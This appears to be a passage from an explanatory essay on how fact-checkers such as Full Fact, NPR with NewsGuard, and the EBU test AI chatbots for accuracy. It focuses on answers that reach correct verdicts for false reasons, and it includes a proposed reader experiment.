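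Full Fact also asked Grok whether Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said he had not, but it falsely attributed a remark to Mamdani. When Full Fact asked again after publication, Grok omitted the remark but now said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Strictly speaking, these statements accompany the verdict rather than support it. If anything, an intervention by the King would make the rumour about his son more plausible. Other entries look more like false reasons. For example, Grok accepted a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as showing people leaving Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. If the question was whether the picture showed Crimea, Gemini correctly rejected the claim but for a false reason.

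Similarly, Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT attributed it to an ordinary building fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, and named an Israeli news outlet and a street. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would be right that the video did not show a missile attack but wrong about what it did show. These two readings are inferences, because Full Fact's list describes the errors but omits the questions and full answers.

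### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact has since started a larger project, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. For ten weeks, the team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, for which staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

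The team scores answers on five criteria. Factuality is whether an answer's statements are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency covers sources and uncertainty, and timeliness covers outdated information. Consistency is whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility includes balance and avoiding the spread of misinformation.

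The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current and varied in how clearly they attributed statements to sources. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Several models also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This mistake can easily produce a right answer with a wrong reason. A reader who lives where the rule applies gets correct practical advice, but may pass it on to a friend elsewhere for whom it is wrong.

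Asking a chatbot the same question every day can expose lucky verdicts that a single test would not reveal. If it answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, and nothing relevant has changed, it probably had no secure basis for the Monday answer. Consistent answers do not show that its reasons are good, though, because a chatbot can give the same bad reason every day.

### False narratives from three governments

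NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that the American public broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of online news sources. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, one of the questions they wrote with a false assumption was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

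NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR entered them into four search engines and also collected the AI summaries that appear above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. It compared the AI answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks by asking three things:

- Did the answer begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
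- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
- Did it end with the correct conclusion?

Three yeses made an answer a "debunk" and three noes a complete fail. Anything else was "muddled". This makes the share of debunks a kind of joint score, because a correct conclusion without any accurate analysis does not qualify. These are three of the possible combinations:

| Accurate opening | Accurate analysis | Correct conclusion | NPR's category |
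|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | debunk |
| yes | no | yes | muddled |
| no | yes | no | muddled |

The second row comes closest to a right verdict without a sound reason, but NPR puts it in the same "muddled" category as answers that mostly repeat the false narrative and add a warning. Meta AI gave one of these when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and included no caution until the sixth paragraph. The muddled category therefore cannot show how often AI reaches a right verdict without a sound reason.

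NPR also judged the reasons leniently. One accurate piece of analysis was enough, and NPR checked only the central statements, so an answer could count as a debunk and still contain a false supporting detail.

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries did so more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's usually failed to. NPR also found that AI summaries left narratives completely unchallenged most often, followed by traditional search results and then chatbots.

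That comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the false narrative, even if few people would click on that link. But every narrative in the test was false, so the test did not measure whether the chatbots also accept true stories.

NPR checked whether the sites cited in AI answers belonged to state-controlled or state-aligned media. Such sites mostly appeared in AI answers about as often as in search results. Claude's failed answers cited them more often than its successful ones, which suggests that bad sources may have contributed to its errors. NPR's check did not cover whether the sources supported the answers.

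NPR also cites a study at Washington University in St. Louis that did examine whether the cited sources supported the claims in Google's AI summaries. About one in nine factual claims lacked that support. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. As NPR reports it, the figure covers individual statements, so it does not show how many correct answers contained an unsupported statement.

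The three tests graded different parts of an answer:

| Test | Final answer | Supporting statements | Sources | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's trial | yes | major errors recorded | false links noted in one example | one retest after publication |
| Full Fact's benchmark | yes | yes | yes | questions repeated daily |
| NPR and NewsGuard | yes | central statements only | links to state media | no |

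In an earlier test by public broadcasters, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That figure does not separate wrong answers from correct ones with bad sourcing.

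### What readers do with a false reason

These tests record what chatbots write but not what readers remember. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured people's beliefs before and after they researched political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true information rose, and belief in false information fell, as much with a chatbot as with a search. This was also true when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

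This result is reassuring about the overall effect of chatbots, at least for the four issues, one country and short sessions in the study. But beliefs can improve on average even if some readers learn a false reason for a true conclusion, and the comparison does not isolate those cases.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an experiment in which users who saw one explanation at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones. The experiment measured an effect on trust, but it does not establish that users adopted or repeated the reasons. An unfaithful explanation may also consist entirely of true statements.

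Experiments directly support the claim that wrong verdicts harm readers, but the claim that false reasons do harm even when the verdict is correct rests mainly on argument. Full Fact's examples show that readers can encounter such reasons, and the trust ratings suggest that they may not notice them.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would tell three groups of readers that the Aldmoor Bridge claim is "supported". One group would see only the verdict, another would see the verdict with the opening date, and the third would see the verdict with the building date. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone to explain the verdict, then ask whether a different bridge, begun in 1887, must have opened before 1900. If the third group said yes more often than the other two, the false reason would have misled readers even though the verdict was correct.
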